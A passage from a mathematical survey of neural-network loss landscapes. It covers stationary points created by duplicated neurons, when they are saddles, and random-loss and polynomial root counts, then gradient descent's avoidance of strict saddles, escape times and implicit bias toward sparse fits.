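| 4 | 24 | 51 | 2.13 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 360 | 181 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 3,720 | 603 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 287,784 | 6,051 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 20,479,560 | 57,003 | 0.0028 | 0.056 |

The bound needs the word "eventually" because it fails at widths 4 and 5 and holds from 6 onwards. The table shows that, with a few spare neurons, the other families outnumber the exact fits only when r* is large. At r* = 4, the exact fits outnumber the others with just one spare neuron.

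Depth increases the ratio between the larger count and the smaller one. The choices in different hidden layers are independent, so their counts multiply. If every hidden layer has the same widths and the narrow network lacks k neurons in each, the ratio for the whole network is the one-layer ratio raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers, a one-layer ratio of 24.1 becomes about 14,000, and a ratio of 0.1 becomes 0.001.

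### Which of these points are saddles

Brea and colleagues reached the same families by constructing paths between equivalent minima. Starting at a minimum, they choose two neurons in the same layer and gradually reduce the distance between their incoming weights, minimising the loss over all the other parameters at each step. Once the incoming weights coincide, they shift the output weights until these are equal too, which leaves the loss unchanged. The two neurons are now identical, so exchanging their labels and retracing the path leads to the equivalent minimum. Brea and colleagues call the halfway point a permutation point.

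A layer of n neurons with no spare neurons has (n − 1)/2 permutation points for every equivalent global minimum, which agrees with G(n − 1, n)/n!. At n = 100 the ratio is 49.5, and merging down to 98 distinct neurons instead of 99 raises it to about 1,205.

A path between two separate minima must cross a saddle, but the saddle need not be at the permutation point. Brea and colleagues tested whether it is, using MNIST handwritten digits and networks with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 neurons each. They trained six teacher networks of each size, then merged two neurons in a student that started as an exact copy of its teacher. In most cases the loss rose all the way to the permutation point, as expected if that point is a saddle, but in a few it peaked earlier. Wider networks had lower barriers, and merging the neurons reduced training accuracy only slightly.

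Ding and colleagues work out when a split point is a minimum and when it is a saddle, for networks with one hidden layer, a single output, squared error and a smooth activation function. Their test uses a matrix they call the inner Hessian of the neuron being split:

H = a Σₖ eₖ σ″(w·xₖ) xₖxₖᵀ.

A short calculation for two copies shows how it works. Give the copies fractions t and 1 − t of the output weight, and move their incoming weights by (1 − t)δ and −tδ. The first-order changes in the predictions cancel. The loss changes by

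½ t(1 − t) δᵀHδ

plus smaller terms. If the narrow network was at a local minimum with non-zero loss, there are three main cases:

- If H has only positive eigenvalues, the wide point is a local minimum for t between 0 and 1 and a saddle otherwise.
- If H has only negative eigenvalues, the wide point is a local minimum for t below 0 or above 1 and a saddle otherwise.
- If H has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

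At t = 0 and t = 1 the second-order term vanishes. If H is definite, these points are still saddles, but they are not strict because the loss falls only at third order. If H is zero because small changes in the neuron's incoming weights do not change its output on the training data, splitting a local minimum creates only local minima. If the narrow network's stationary point is a saddle, every split of it is also a saddle, because the wider network can reproduce any change to the narrow network that lowers the loss.

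Widening a network often makes it possible to escape a bad local minimum, but only at some values of t. A family that G counts may therefore contain a whole stretch of spurious local minima.

The calculation also shows that the Hessian at a permutation point can have several negative eigenvalues, not at most one, as Brea and colleagues state. A permutation point has t = ½, so every negative eigenvalue of H gives a separate downward direction. Brea and colleagues also describe a plateau with one dimension for each neuron in the next layer. The loss is constant across all those dimensions, but when that layer has more than one neuron, the gradient is guaranteed to be zero only where each copy's output weights are a multiple of the original's. Şimşek and colleagues include that restriction in their definition.

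### Expected numbers in random losses

G and T count only the points that symmetry produces, and Şimşek and colleagues leave open whether wide networks have others. The Kac–Rice formula takes a different approach. It treats the loss as random, because the data are random, and gives the average number of stationary points of any origin:

E[number] = ∫ p_θ(0) · E[ |det ∇²L(θ)| given that ∇L(θ) = 0 ] dθ.

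Here p_θ(0) is the probability density of the gradient at θ, evaluated at zero. Near a sharply curved minimum, the gradient passes through zero quickly, so it is nearly zero over a smaller region than near a shallow one. The determinant of the Hessian corrects for this difference so that each minimum counts as one point.

A simple example of the formula is the loss L(θ) = A sin θ − B cos θ, where θ is a point on a circle and A and B are independent standard normal variables. The slope at any θ is standard normal, so its density at zero is 1/√(2π). The second derivative at the same θ is an independent standard normal variable, so its average absolute value is √(2/π). The product of these is 1/π, and integrating it over the circle's length of 2π gives 2 stationary points, which is correct because the loss has one maximum and one minimum.

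*Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) lists the conditions for a version of the formula. The gradient must be a smooth Gaussian random field, its covariance must be non-degenerate at every point, and the probability of a stationary point with a singular Hessian must be zero. Copied neurons violate the last condition because the Hessian is singular along every flat family.

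A training loss is usually not Gaussian even when the inputs are, so Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, apply the formula to a larger Gaussian process whose zeros correspond to the stationary points. This gives an upper bound on how fast the expected number of local minima grows. The bound covers networks with one hidden layer, but it assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth loss, a fixed number of neurons, and a number of examples n proportional to the input dimension d. It also leaves out weight settings where the neurons' incoming vectors are linearly dependent or nearly so. This excludes the copied neurons that G counts, so the two methods apply to different parts of the same loss.

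*Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) analyses models that depend on the input through a single projection, as one neuron does. It shows that when the average loss over all possible data has a unique minimum, there is typically a constant such that the expected number of local minima of the training loss no longer grows exponentially once n/d, the ratio of training examples to input dimension, exceeds it. Earlier results of this generality needed n to grow like d log d.

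*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) studies phase retrieval, the task of recovering a signal from measurements without their signs. Its bound rules out spurious local minima once n/d passes a finite threshold, but the expected number of saddles with relatively few downward directions still grows exponentially at every finite n/d. The derivation uses methods from theoretical physics and is not a full proof.

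The expected number of local minima can also mislead, because rare datasets can dominate it. Suppose the loss has e^(2n) local minima with probability e^(−n) over datasets, and none otherwise. The expected number is e^n, although almost every dataset gives none. Asgari and colleagues warn that the mean generally grows at a different rate from the typical number. A large expected number therefore does not show that minima are common, although a small one is strong evidence that they are rare.

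### Root counts for polynomial equations

For linear networks trained with squared error, setting the gradient to zero gives one polynomial equation per weight. Bézout's theorem bounds the number of isolated solutions by the product of the equations' degrees. With L layers of weights, the predictions have degree L, the loss has degree 2L and each partial derivative has degree 2L − 1. A network with M weights therefore has at most (2L − 1)^M isolated stationary points.

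The theorem does not limit continuous families such as the hyperbola of minima of ½(uv − 1)². Adding a penalty like Hoff's, (λ/2)(u² + v²) with λ between 0 and 1, breaks up the family and leaves the equations

(uv − 1)v + λu = 0 and (uv − 1)u + λv = 0.

Both equations have degree 3, so the bound is 9. As before, every solution has u² = v². The case u = v gives the origin and two points with u = ±√(1 − λ). The case u = −v gives the origin again and two imaginary points with u = ±i√(1 + λ). The system therefore has five complex solutions, three of which are real weight settings.

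The gap between Bézout's bound and the number of stationary points widens quickly with network size. A linear autoencoder with five inputs and two hidden units has 20 weights, so the bound is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. If we count equivalent weight settings once, as in the previous section, there are 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 stationary points. Bézout's bound needs no assumptions about the data, but it applies only to polynomial equations, includes complex solutions and doesn't identify which solutions are minima.

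### Counts and volumes

Families of stationary points differ in dimension as well as number. A network with two inputs, one output and five hidden neurons has 15 weights, and four hidden neurons would be enough for an exact fit. In the table above, its 360 families of exact fits consist of 240 lines and 120 planes. Its 181 other families consist of 150 planes, 30 three-dimensional families and one four-dimensional family. Only this smaller group includes families with more than two dimensions. All the families in both groups have zero volume in the 15-dimensional space of weights.

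The chance that training ends at a family depends on the volume of its basin of attraction, which the count does not measure. The basins of isolated strict saddles can have zero total volume however many saddles there are, whereas a single stretch of spurious local minima can have a basin of positive volume. In the separable loss of the previous section, exact fits were a tiny minority of the stationary points, yet gradient flow almost always reached one. In the five-neuron network, exact fits outnumber the other families by two to one in the table, but some of Şimşek and colleagues' training runs at this size fail to reach one.

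## Why gradient descent rarely ends at a saddle, and how long it can be delayed

The loss x² − y² has a strict saddle at the origin, and its gradient is (2x, −2y). Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η. After t steps,

xₜ = (1 − 2η)^t x₀ and yₜ = (1 + 2η)^t y₀.

For any step size η between 0 and 1, x shrinks to zero, and y grows without limit unless y starts at exactly zero. Gradient descent therefore converges to the saddle only from points on the line y = 0. A line has zero area, so a starting point drawn from any distribution with a density has zero probability of lying on it. With η = ¼, x halves at every step and y grows by half. If the starting point is (1, 0.001), y passes 1 after 18 steps, when x is about 0.000004.

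On other losses, a run can also jump onto such a line from far away. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses the example ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin. The paper says that only starts on the x-axis reach the saddle, which is true of gradient flow but not of gradient descent. One step of gradient descent multiplies y by 1 + η − ηy², which is zero when y² = 1 + 1/η. With η = 0.1, any start with y = ±√11, about ±3.317, lands on the axis in one step, and starts with y ≈ ±4.32 land there in two. There are infinitely many such lines, but they are countable, so together they still have zero area.

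### The strict-saddle theorem

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random starting point has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. The theorem requires that the starting point comes from a distribution with a density, the loss has continuous second derivatives, its curvature never exceeds some constant K in size, and the step size is below 1/K.

The proof starts near the saddle, where an update multiplies small displacements by approximately I − ηH, with H the Hessian. A direction of negative curvature −λ gives this matrix an eigenvalue of 1 + ηλ, so displacements in that direction grow. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, there is a neighbourhood B of the saddle and a surface W through the saddle such that any run that stays in B forever must lie on W. This surface has at least one dimension fewer than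 the full space. For x² − y², W is the line y = 0.

A run that converges to the saddle eventually stays in B, so after some number of steps k it is on W. Because η is below 1/K, all eigenvalues of I − ηH are positive everywhere, and the update is one-to-one with a smooth inverse. The points that reach W after k updates therefore have zero volume, as W does. Every starting point that leads to the saddle is in one of these sets, and because there is only one set for each k, their union also has zero volume.

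The argument still works if there are 2^p saddles, because the bad starting points then form 2^p sets of zero volume, and their union also has zero volume. A continuous family of saddles is harder to handle, because uncountably many sets of zero volume can fill a space, as points fill a square. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, also from 2016, covers this case. W contains every run that stays in B, including one that converges to a different saddle in B, so a single W can serve a whole patch of saddles. By Lindelöf's lemma, countably many patches cover all the saddles. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) uses the same argument for several other methods, including coordinate descent and mirror descent.

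The theorem does not guarantee that a run converges. Lee and colleagues show that it does if the weights stay bounded and the loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, a lower bound on the gradient's norm near stationary points that holds for every polynomial.

### What this gives for the product parameterisation

As shown earlier, linear regression with β = u∘v has only global minima and strict saddles (Lemma 2.1 of Zhao and colleagues). Their Lemma 2.2 guarantees that gradient descent from a random start with a small enough step size leads to a global minimum with probability one. This guarantee follows if the run converges, because the limit must be a stationary point and the theorem rules out the strict saddles.

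The paper proves Lemma 2.2 by citing the 2016 theorem of Lee and colleagues, but this loss doesn't meet that theorem's conditions. The loss is a polynomial of degree four in the weights, so no constant K bounds its curvature everywhere. Many of its saddles also lie on continuous surfaces, so they aren't isolated.

In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2025) remove both obstacles by proving that, for any loss with continuous second derivatives, gradient descent avoids strict saddles at almost every fixed step size. The older proof used the bound on η to make the update invertible everywhere, but the update's Jacobian, I − ηH, only needs to be invertible at almost every point. At any given point, the determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in η that equals 1 when η = 0, so only finitely many step sizes make it zero. Therefore, for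 almost every η, the points where the determinant is zero have zero volume.

Lemma 2.2 also requires the weights to stay bounded, which Zhao and colleagues do not check. When the data determine a single best β, a short calculation settles it. Writing gⱼ for the slope of the original loss along βⱼ, as before, one update gives

new (uⱼ² − vⱼ²) = (1 − η²gⱼ²) · old (uⱼ² − vⱼ²).

With small steps, the gap between uⱼ² and vⱼ² never grows, and the falling loss keeps the product uⱼvⱼ bounded, so both weights stay bounded. With more coefficients than examples, the loss alone no longer bounds β, so the proof needs a further argument.

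"With probability one" allows exceptions, such as the coordinate mentioned earlier whose two weights both start at exactly zero and never move. A single zero weight is harmless under gradient descent, because the other weight moves it. Starting with uⱼ = vⱼ is riskier, because the two weights receive identical updates and stay equal, so their product cannot become negative. On the loss ½(uv + 1)², whose minima have uv = −1, a run from u = v = 0.1 with a small step size converges to the saddle at the origin.

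### How long one saddle delays training

A run that will not end at a saddle can still spend a long time near it. Suppose uⱼ and vⱼ start at a small size α, and gⱼ = −λ stays roughly constant while they are small. Under gradient flow,

d(uⱼ + vⱼ)/dt = λ(uⱼ + vⱼ) and d(uⱼ − vⱼ)/dt = −λ(uⱼ − vⱼ).

The sum grows like e^(λt) while the difference decays. (If gⱼ is positive, the difference grows and the sum decays.) Growing from size α to size 1 therefore takes time log(1/α)/λ, where log is the natural logarithm. Gradient descent needs log(1/α)/log(1 + ηλ) steps, or roughly log(1/α)/(ηλ).

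With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 10^−5, escape takes 121 steps. Reducing α to 10^−10 only doubles this to 242, while keeping α at 10^−5 and reducing λ to 0.01 raises it to 11,519. A saddle that curves only slightly downwards therefore delays gradient descent more than starting very close to a sharply curved one.

While the weights are near the saddle, the loss barely changes. For ½(uv − 1)² with u = v = 10^−5 at the start, gradient flow brings both weights to ½ at time 10.96. Halfway to that time, the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.499994, so it would be hard to tell from the loss alone that the run had not stopped.

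An unlucky random start rarely lengthens the delay much. If both weights are independent and uniform between −α and α, the probability that their sum has absolute value below δα is about δ. Doubling the delay from 121 steps to 242 would require a sum around 100,000 times smaller than usual, which happens in about one in 100,000 starts.

Zhao and colleagues find a similar time for sparse regression. The first stage of training, in which the large coefficients grow from their small starting values, takes on the order of log(p/α)/(ηm) steps, where p is the number of coefficients and m is the smallest of the large ones. Their inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so gⱼ at the origin is close to minus the true coefficient, and m takes the place of λ. The length of this stage grows only logarithmically with p, even though the number of saddles can grow exponentially with p.

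### A chain of saddles can take exponential time

The logarithm keeps the escape time short only if the run does not get too close to the next saddle while leaving the current one. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) construct a loss on which the run does get too close. Near the first saddle, the loss behaves like −γx₁² + κx₂², with κ larger than γ. Once x₁ has grown enough, the run enters a region where x₁ settles at a new value and the loss curves downwards along x₂ instead. But each step near the first saddle has multiplied x₂ by 1 − 2ηκ, so x₂ is tiny when it starts to grow. If the run leaves the first saddle at step t₁, it leaves the second no earlier than step t₁(κ + γ)/γ. With d saddles in a row, this lower bound is multiplied by (κ + γ)/γ at each new saddle.

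A simplified version shows how quickly the delay grows. Let γ = 1, κ = e ≈ 2.718 and η = 1/(4κ), so that a waiting coordinate halves at each step and an escaping one grows by 18.4 per cent. If every coordinate starts at ½ and counts as having escaped when it reaches 1, the run leaves the first five saddles at steps 5, 30, 158, 811 and 4,145. Leaving the tenth would take about 14 million steps. A run in ordinary double-precision arithmetic would never get that far, because by the time it left the fifth saddle, the sixth coordinate should have halved 4,145 times, which takes it far below the smallest positive number the computer can store. Rounding would then prevent it from growing back.

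Du and colleagues smooth the joins between the regions and reflect the construction in every coordinate, which produces 2^d minima. They prove that gradient descent started uniformly at random in the cube [−1, 1]^d stays at least a fixed distance from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. The loss is fairly regular, with bounds on its size, slope and curvature that grow only polynomially with d. In experiments with d = 5 and d = 10, each plateau was longer than the last by a roughly constant factor.

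The delay comes from the d saddles that a run passes in sequence, not from the total number of saddles. The separable loss Σⱼ ¼(uⱼ² − bⱼ)² has 3^p stationary points, but its weights all move away from zero at the same time, so adding more weights with similar targets hardly lengthens the delay. Du and colleagues also place the minima outside the cube of starting points and leave open whether their result holds when the minima are inside it. Zuo (2020) shows in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* that an exponential delay is possible even with two variables.

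### Adding noise

A small random push restores the size of the coordinate that has shrunk. In the simplified chain, a push that resets the next coordinate to 0.01 reduces the wait to about 28 steps per saddle, so passing ten saddles takes about 280 steps instead of 14 million.

Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, turn this into an algorithm. Whenever the gradient is small and the weights have not been perturbed recently, the algorithm moves them to a random point in a small ball around their current position and continues with ordinary gradient descent. If the loss has not fallen enough after a set number of steps, the algorithm returns the point from before the move. The analysis relies on the fact that the region from which a run would remain stuck is a thin band around the saddle, so a random point in the ball is unlikely to fall inside it.

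With high probability, the algorithm finds a point with a gradient no larger than ε and no curvature below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how quickly the Hessian changes. The number of steps is proportional to 1/ε² and grows with the number of weights only as the fourth power of its logarithm. Apart from the logarithms, this matches the standard bound for reaching any point with a small gradient, saddles included. The guarantee still allows shallow saddles. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the curvature threshold is −0.01, so a saddle whose steepest downward curvature is −0.005 satisfies it. On the loss Du and colleagues constructed, the algorithm reaches a minimum in polynomial time.

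A later paper, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), proves a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data. With added perturbations, the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The perturbations matter because sampling noise may not act in every direction, as Lee and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper. In the product parameterisation, for example, if uⱼ and vⱼ are both zero, their slopes are zero on every sample, so random sampling never moves them.

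### Step sizes outside the theorem

Musat and Boumal's result holds for almost every step size, and they give an example where it fails for a single value. Their loss is ½(x₁² − x₂²) near the origin, which makes the origin a strict saddle, and ½(x₁² + x₂²) at distances greater than 2, with a smooth transition in between. With η = 1, gradient descent from any point in the outer region lands exactly on the saddle after one step. With a slightly different step size, the first step misses the saddle and x₂ grows from there. The result also depends on continuous second derivatives, and they cite functions with only a continuous gradient where a set of starting points with positive volume leads to a stationary point with a quadratically descending direction.

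For linear networks with squared loss, gradient descent avoids strict saddles at every step size η. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) prove in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* that, for any η, the points that one update sends into a set of zero volume also form a set of zero volume. The result follows from combining this with Musat and Boumal's version of the local argument.

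But large steps can also prevent training from reaching a minimum. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. On ½(uv − 1)², the curvature across the valley of minima is u² + v², which is at least 2. Every minimum is therefore unstable for η above 1, and Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar show that the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a minimum has zero area. They prove that every linear network with squared loss has such a threshold. In their experiments with small nonlinear networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, full-batch training never converged at step sizes above 1.

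Practitioners often reduce the step size during training. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, extend the result to schedules that are fixed in advance and shrink the steps to zero. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sizes add up to infinity. After k steps, a displacement along a direction of curvature −λ has grown by a factor of (1 + η₁λ)(1 + η₂λ)…(1 + ηₖλ), which stays bounded if the sum is finite.

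### Products of three or more weights

With three or more weights per coefficient, the origin is no longer a strict saddle, so the theorem does not apply to it. Gradient descent can converge to such non-strict saddles. In Musat and Boumal's example, x³, gradient descent with a small step size converges to the stationary point at zero from a whole interval of positive starting points.

Gradient flow on ½(uvw − 1)² can converge to the saddle at the origin only from a set of starting points with zero volume. The squares of all three weights change at the same rate, so u² − v² and v² − w² stay constant. Both differences are zero at the origin, so a run can converge there only if |u| = |v| = |w| at the start. The points that satisfy this condition form four lines through the origin.

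The length of the delay depends on the number of weights, r. If all r weights have the same small size w and the slope of the original loss is −1, each weight grows at the rate w^(r−1). For r = 2 this is the exponential growth described above, but for larger r, growth near the origin is much slower. If we ignore the slowdown near the target, the weights take the following times to grow from α to 1:

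| Starting size α | Two weights | Three weights | Four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 4,999.5 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 99,999 | about 5 billion |

Deep linear networks behave the same way. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) points out that with D layers of weights, the first D − 1 derivatives of the loss vanish at the origin. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derive escape times for nonlinear networks with smooth activations such as tanh. They start r layers at a small scale ε and the others at scale one. The escape time is of order log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2 and ε^−(r−2)/Γ for r ≥ 3, where Γ is the length of the average of the input vector times the target output. The delay therefore depends mainly on how many layers start small, and even a deep network has only a logarithmic delay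 if just two of its layers do. The result requires Γ to be positive, so it does not cover targets with no linear correlation with the inputs.

Depth can delay gradient descent even when the weights are not tiny. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that training a product of k scalar weights can take a number of steps exponential in k. The derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to the product of the other k − 1 weights. With 20 weights of ½, that product is about 0.000002, which shrinks each step.

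### Losses with spurious local minima

If a loss has spurious local minima, avoiding saddles does not guarantee a good fit. The loss ¼(x² − 1)² + 0.1x has its global minimum near x = −1.05 and a spurious minimum near x = 0.95, separated by a local maximum near x = 0.10. With small steps, gradient descent started anywhere between the maximum and the spurious minimum converges to the spurious minimum, so its basin has positive length.

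The strict-saddle theorem is so useful for the product parameterisation of linear regression because that loss has no spurious minima. Wide neural networks can have them, and copied neurons sometimes create whole stretches of them. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, can also have spurious minima, and their losses have kinks where the theorem's smoothness condition fails.

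## Which exact fit is reached, and why starting small matters

When linear regression has more coefficients than training examples, writing β = u∘v changes which exact fit training reaches, although the set of coefficient vectors that fit the data exactly stays the same. The size of the initial weights also changes which exact fit training reaches.

Plain gradient descent on β is the simplest case. Each update subtracts ηXᵀ(Xβ − y)/n, which is a linear combination of the training inputs (the rows of X), so if β starts at zero, it remains such a combination. Only one exact fit has this form, the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector d with Xd = 0. This d is perpendicular to every row of X, and therefore to the smallest-norm fit, so by Pythagoras it adds ‖d‖² to the squared norm. The survey *On the Implicit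 Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that from a non-zero start, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to where it began.

In the earlier case with one training example, input (1, 2) and output 2, β moves from the origin along the direction (1, 2) and stops at (0.4, 0.8).

### How the product changes the path

Now train u and v instead. Pesme and Flammarion start every uⱼ at √2·α and every vⱼ at zero, which puts β at zero without putting the weights on the saddle. With gⱼ for the slope of the original loss along βⱼ, gradient flow obeys

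duⱼ/dt = −vⱼgⱼ and dvⱼ/dt = −uⱼgⱼ.

The derivative of uⱼ² − vⱼ² is −2uⱼvⱼgⱼ + 2uⱼvⱼgⱼ = 0, so this difference keeps its starting value of 2α² forever. As a result, uⱼ never reaches zero, and βⱼ alone determines both weights. The equation for βⱼ then no longer mentions them:

dβⱼ/dt = −(uⱼ² + vⱼ²)gⱼ = −2√(βⱼ² + α⁴) · gⱼ.

Plain gradient flow on β has a factor of 1 in place of 2√(βⱼ² + α⁴). When α is large, this second factor is close to 2α² for every coefficient, so the path is almost the same as that of plain gradient flow. When α is small, a coefficient moves at a speed proportional to its own size, so one that becomes larger early on then grows faster than the rest.

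These equations have an exact solution. Let Gⱼ be the integral of gⱼ from the start of training to time t. The sum uⱼ + vⱼ equals √2·α·e^(−Gⱼ) and the difference uⱼ − vⱼ equals √2·α·e^(Gⱼ). Since the product uⱼvⱼ is a quarter of the squared sum minus the squared difference,

βⱼ = α² sinh(−2Gⱼ).

Inverting this gives ½ arcsinh(βⱼ/α²) = −Gⱼ. The left-hand side is the derivative with respect to βⱼ of a convex function known as the hyperbolic entropy,

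φ(β) = ½ Σⱼ [βⱼ arcsinh(βⱼ/α²) − √(βⱼ² + α⁴) + α²].

Differentiating in time then gives

d∇φ(β)/dt = −∇L(β).

A path that satisfies an equation of this form is a mirror flow with potential φ. If φ were ½‖β‖², ∇φ(β) would equal β and the mirror flow would be ordinary gradient flow. With any other potential, the loss gradient determines how ∇φ(β) changes, and β changes as a result.

The potential also determines where the path ends. For an exact fit z, define the Bregman divergence

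D(z, β) = φ(z) − φ(β) − ∇φ(β)·(z − β),

which is never negative and is zero only when β = z. Along the mirror flow its rate of change is ∇L(β)·(z − β), which works out to −‖Xβ − y‖²/n. This rate does not depend on z, so the path approaches every exact fit at the same rate in this measure. The exact fit it finally reaches has divergence zero, the smallest possible, so it must also have had the smallest divergence at the start. At β = 0 both φ and its gradient vanish, and D(z, 0) is just φ(z). The limit is therefore the exact fit that minimises the hyperbolic entropy.

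Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived this characterisation for every α, assuming that gradient flow reaches an exact fit. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2023), in *More is Less*, removed that assumption using the Bregman argument. Because the divergence never grows, β stays bounded even when there are more coefficients than examples.

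### The two-coefficient example

With the single input (1, 2), the slope along β₂ is always twice the slope along β₁, so G₂ = 2G₁. Writing ν for −G₁, the limit has β₁ = α² sinh(2ν) and β₂ = α² sinh(4ν). Substituting these into β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 and using sinh(4ν) = 2 sinh(2ν) cosh(2ν) leaves one equation,

β₁ + 4β₁√(1 + β₁²/α⁴) = 2.

| Initialisation scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
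| 1 | 0.379 | 0.810 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.996 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of these fit the training example perfectly. As α shrinks, the limit moves from the fit with the least Euclidean norm to the one with the least ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values that the lasso penalises.

The shape of φ explains the two ends of the table. The hyperbolic entropy is close to βⱼ²/(4α²) when |βⱼ| is much smaller than α², so minimising it means minimising the sum of squares. It is close to |βⱼ| log(1/α) when |βⱼ| is much larger than α², so for small α minimising it is nearly the same as minimising the ℓ1 norm.

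The formula for βⱼ also explains why the small coefficient stays small. To grow from a tiny α to an ordinary size, a coefficient needs an accumulated slope |Gⱼ| of about log(1/α). In the example, β₂ accumulates slope twice as fast as β₁, so when β₂ reaches an ordinary size, β₁ has only half the slope it needs and its size is still only about α. By then β₂ has fitted the data, so the gradient vanishes and β₁ stops growing. In larger problems, coefficients grow large at different times, which produces the saddle-to-saddle path described in the next section.

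A smaller start therefore brings training closer to the truth if (0, 1) generated the data, and takes it further away if (2, 0) did.

### From a conjecture to proofs

The idea came from a 2017 paper in which Gunasekar and colleagues observed that gradient descent on a product of two matrices, started near zero, tends to reach the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They conjectured that this holds in general. For diagonal matrices, the nuclear norm is the ℓ1 norm of the diagonal entries. Zhao and colleagues point out that the supporting argument relies on the assumption that the endpoint varies continuously as the starting point shrinks to zero, which is hard to check.

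They give two informal arguments of their own for the product parameterisation. The first is that plain gradient descent tends towards small Euclidean norms, so gradient descent on the weights should lead to a small ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² and therefore, as with Hoff's penalty, a small ℓ1 norm. This gives the right limit, but Woodworth and colleagues show that the reasoning is not exact. At intermediate α, gradient flow does not reach the nearest exact fit in weight space, and that nearest fit approaches the least ℓ1 norm much faster as α shrinks than the one gradient flow reaches. The second argument uses the accumulated slopes. Divided by log(1/α), they tend to 1 or −1 for non-zero coefficients, with the opposite sign to the coefficient, and stay between −1 and 1 for the rest, which matches the optimality conditions for the least ℓ1 norm.

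Zhao and colleagues then proved recovery for gradient descent under a strong condition on the inputs, described below. Woodworth and colleagues' formula needs no such condition, but it describes gradient flow. Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, proved that the limit itself converges to a particular minimiser of the ℓ1 norm. Earlier proofs showed only that the ℓ1 norm of the limit approaches the smallest possible value, and a vector can have almost the smallest norm and still be far from a vector that attains it.

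### How small the start must be

An example with two sparse fits of nearly equal ℓ1 norm shows why that distinction matters. If the training input becomes (1, 1.01) and the output becomes 1.01, the sparse exact fits are (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), and (0, 1) has the smaller ℓ1 norm by one per cent. With α = 0.01, gradient flow ends at about (0.479, 0.525). The ℓ1 norm there is only half a per cent above the minimum, but the endpoint is far from (0, 1). Reducing α to 10^−10 moves the endpoint only to (0.389, 0.615).

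The cause is that φ approaches a multiple of the ℓ1 norm very slowly as α shrinks. If φ were exactly a multiple of the ℓ1 norm, its slope in βⱼ would be the same for positive coefficients of every size. At α = 0.01, the slope is 4.95 for a coefficient of 1 and 2.65 for a coefficient of 0.01. At α = 10^−10, the slopes are 23.4 and 21.1, still 11 per cent apart. The gap hardly changes as α shrinks, while the slopes grow like log(1/α).

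For any fixed dataset, convergence is eventually faster than logarithmic. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove that if the least-ℓ1 fit is unique, the distance between it and the fit gradient descent reaches shrinks in proportion to α^(2(1−ρ)), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. They also prove a matching lower bound, so the rate cannot be improved. The exponent depends on ρ, which measures how close another exact fit comes to having the same ℓ1 norm. Moving from the least-ℓ1 fit to another exact fit makes some zero coefficients non-zero, but it can reduce the total absolute value of the coefficients that were already non-zero. The largest possible reduction per unit of absolute value added to the zero coefficients is ρ.

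In the original example, moving from (0, 1) in the direction (2, −1) takes 1 from the second coordinate for every 2 it adds to the first, so ρ = ½ and the distance falls in proportion to α. This matches the table, where β₁ is close to 0.7α for small α. In the nearly tied example, ρ = 1/1.01, and once α is small, halving the distance requires making α about 10^15 times smaller. Wind and colleagues prove that no single pair of constants gives a power-law bound for every dataset, so when nothing is known about the data, we have to rely on the logarithmic bound.

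Gradient descent also takes longer from a smaller start. The time to leave the saddle at the origin grows like log(1/α), as calculated earlier, while the worst-case excess in the ℓ1 norm falls like 1/log(1/α), so halving the excess roughly doubles the escape time. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that the required starts may be too small to reach in experiments, and they recommend using the largest α that generalises well.

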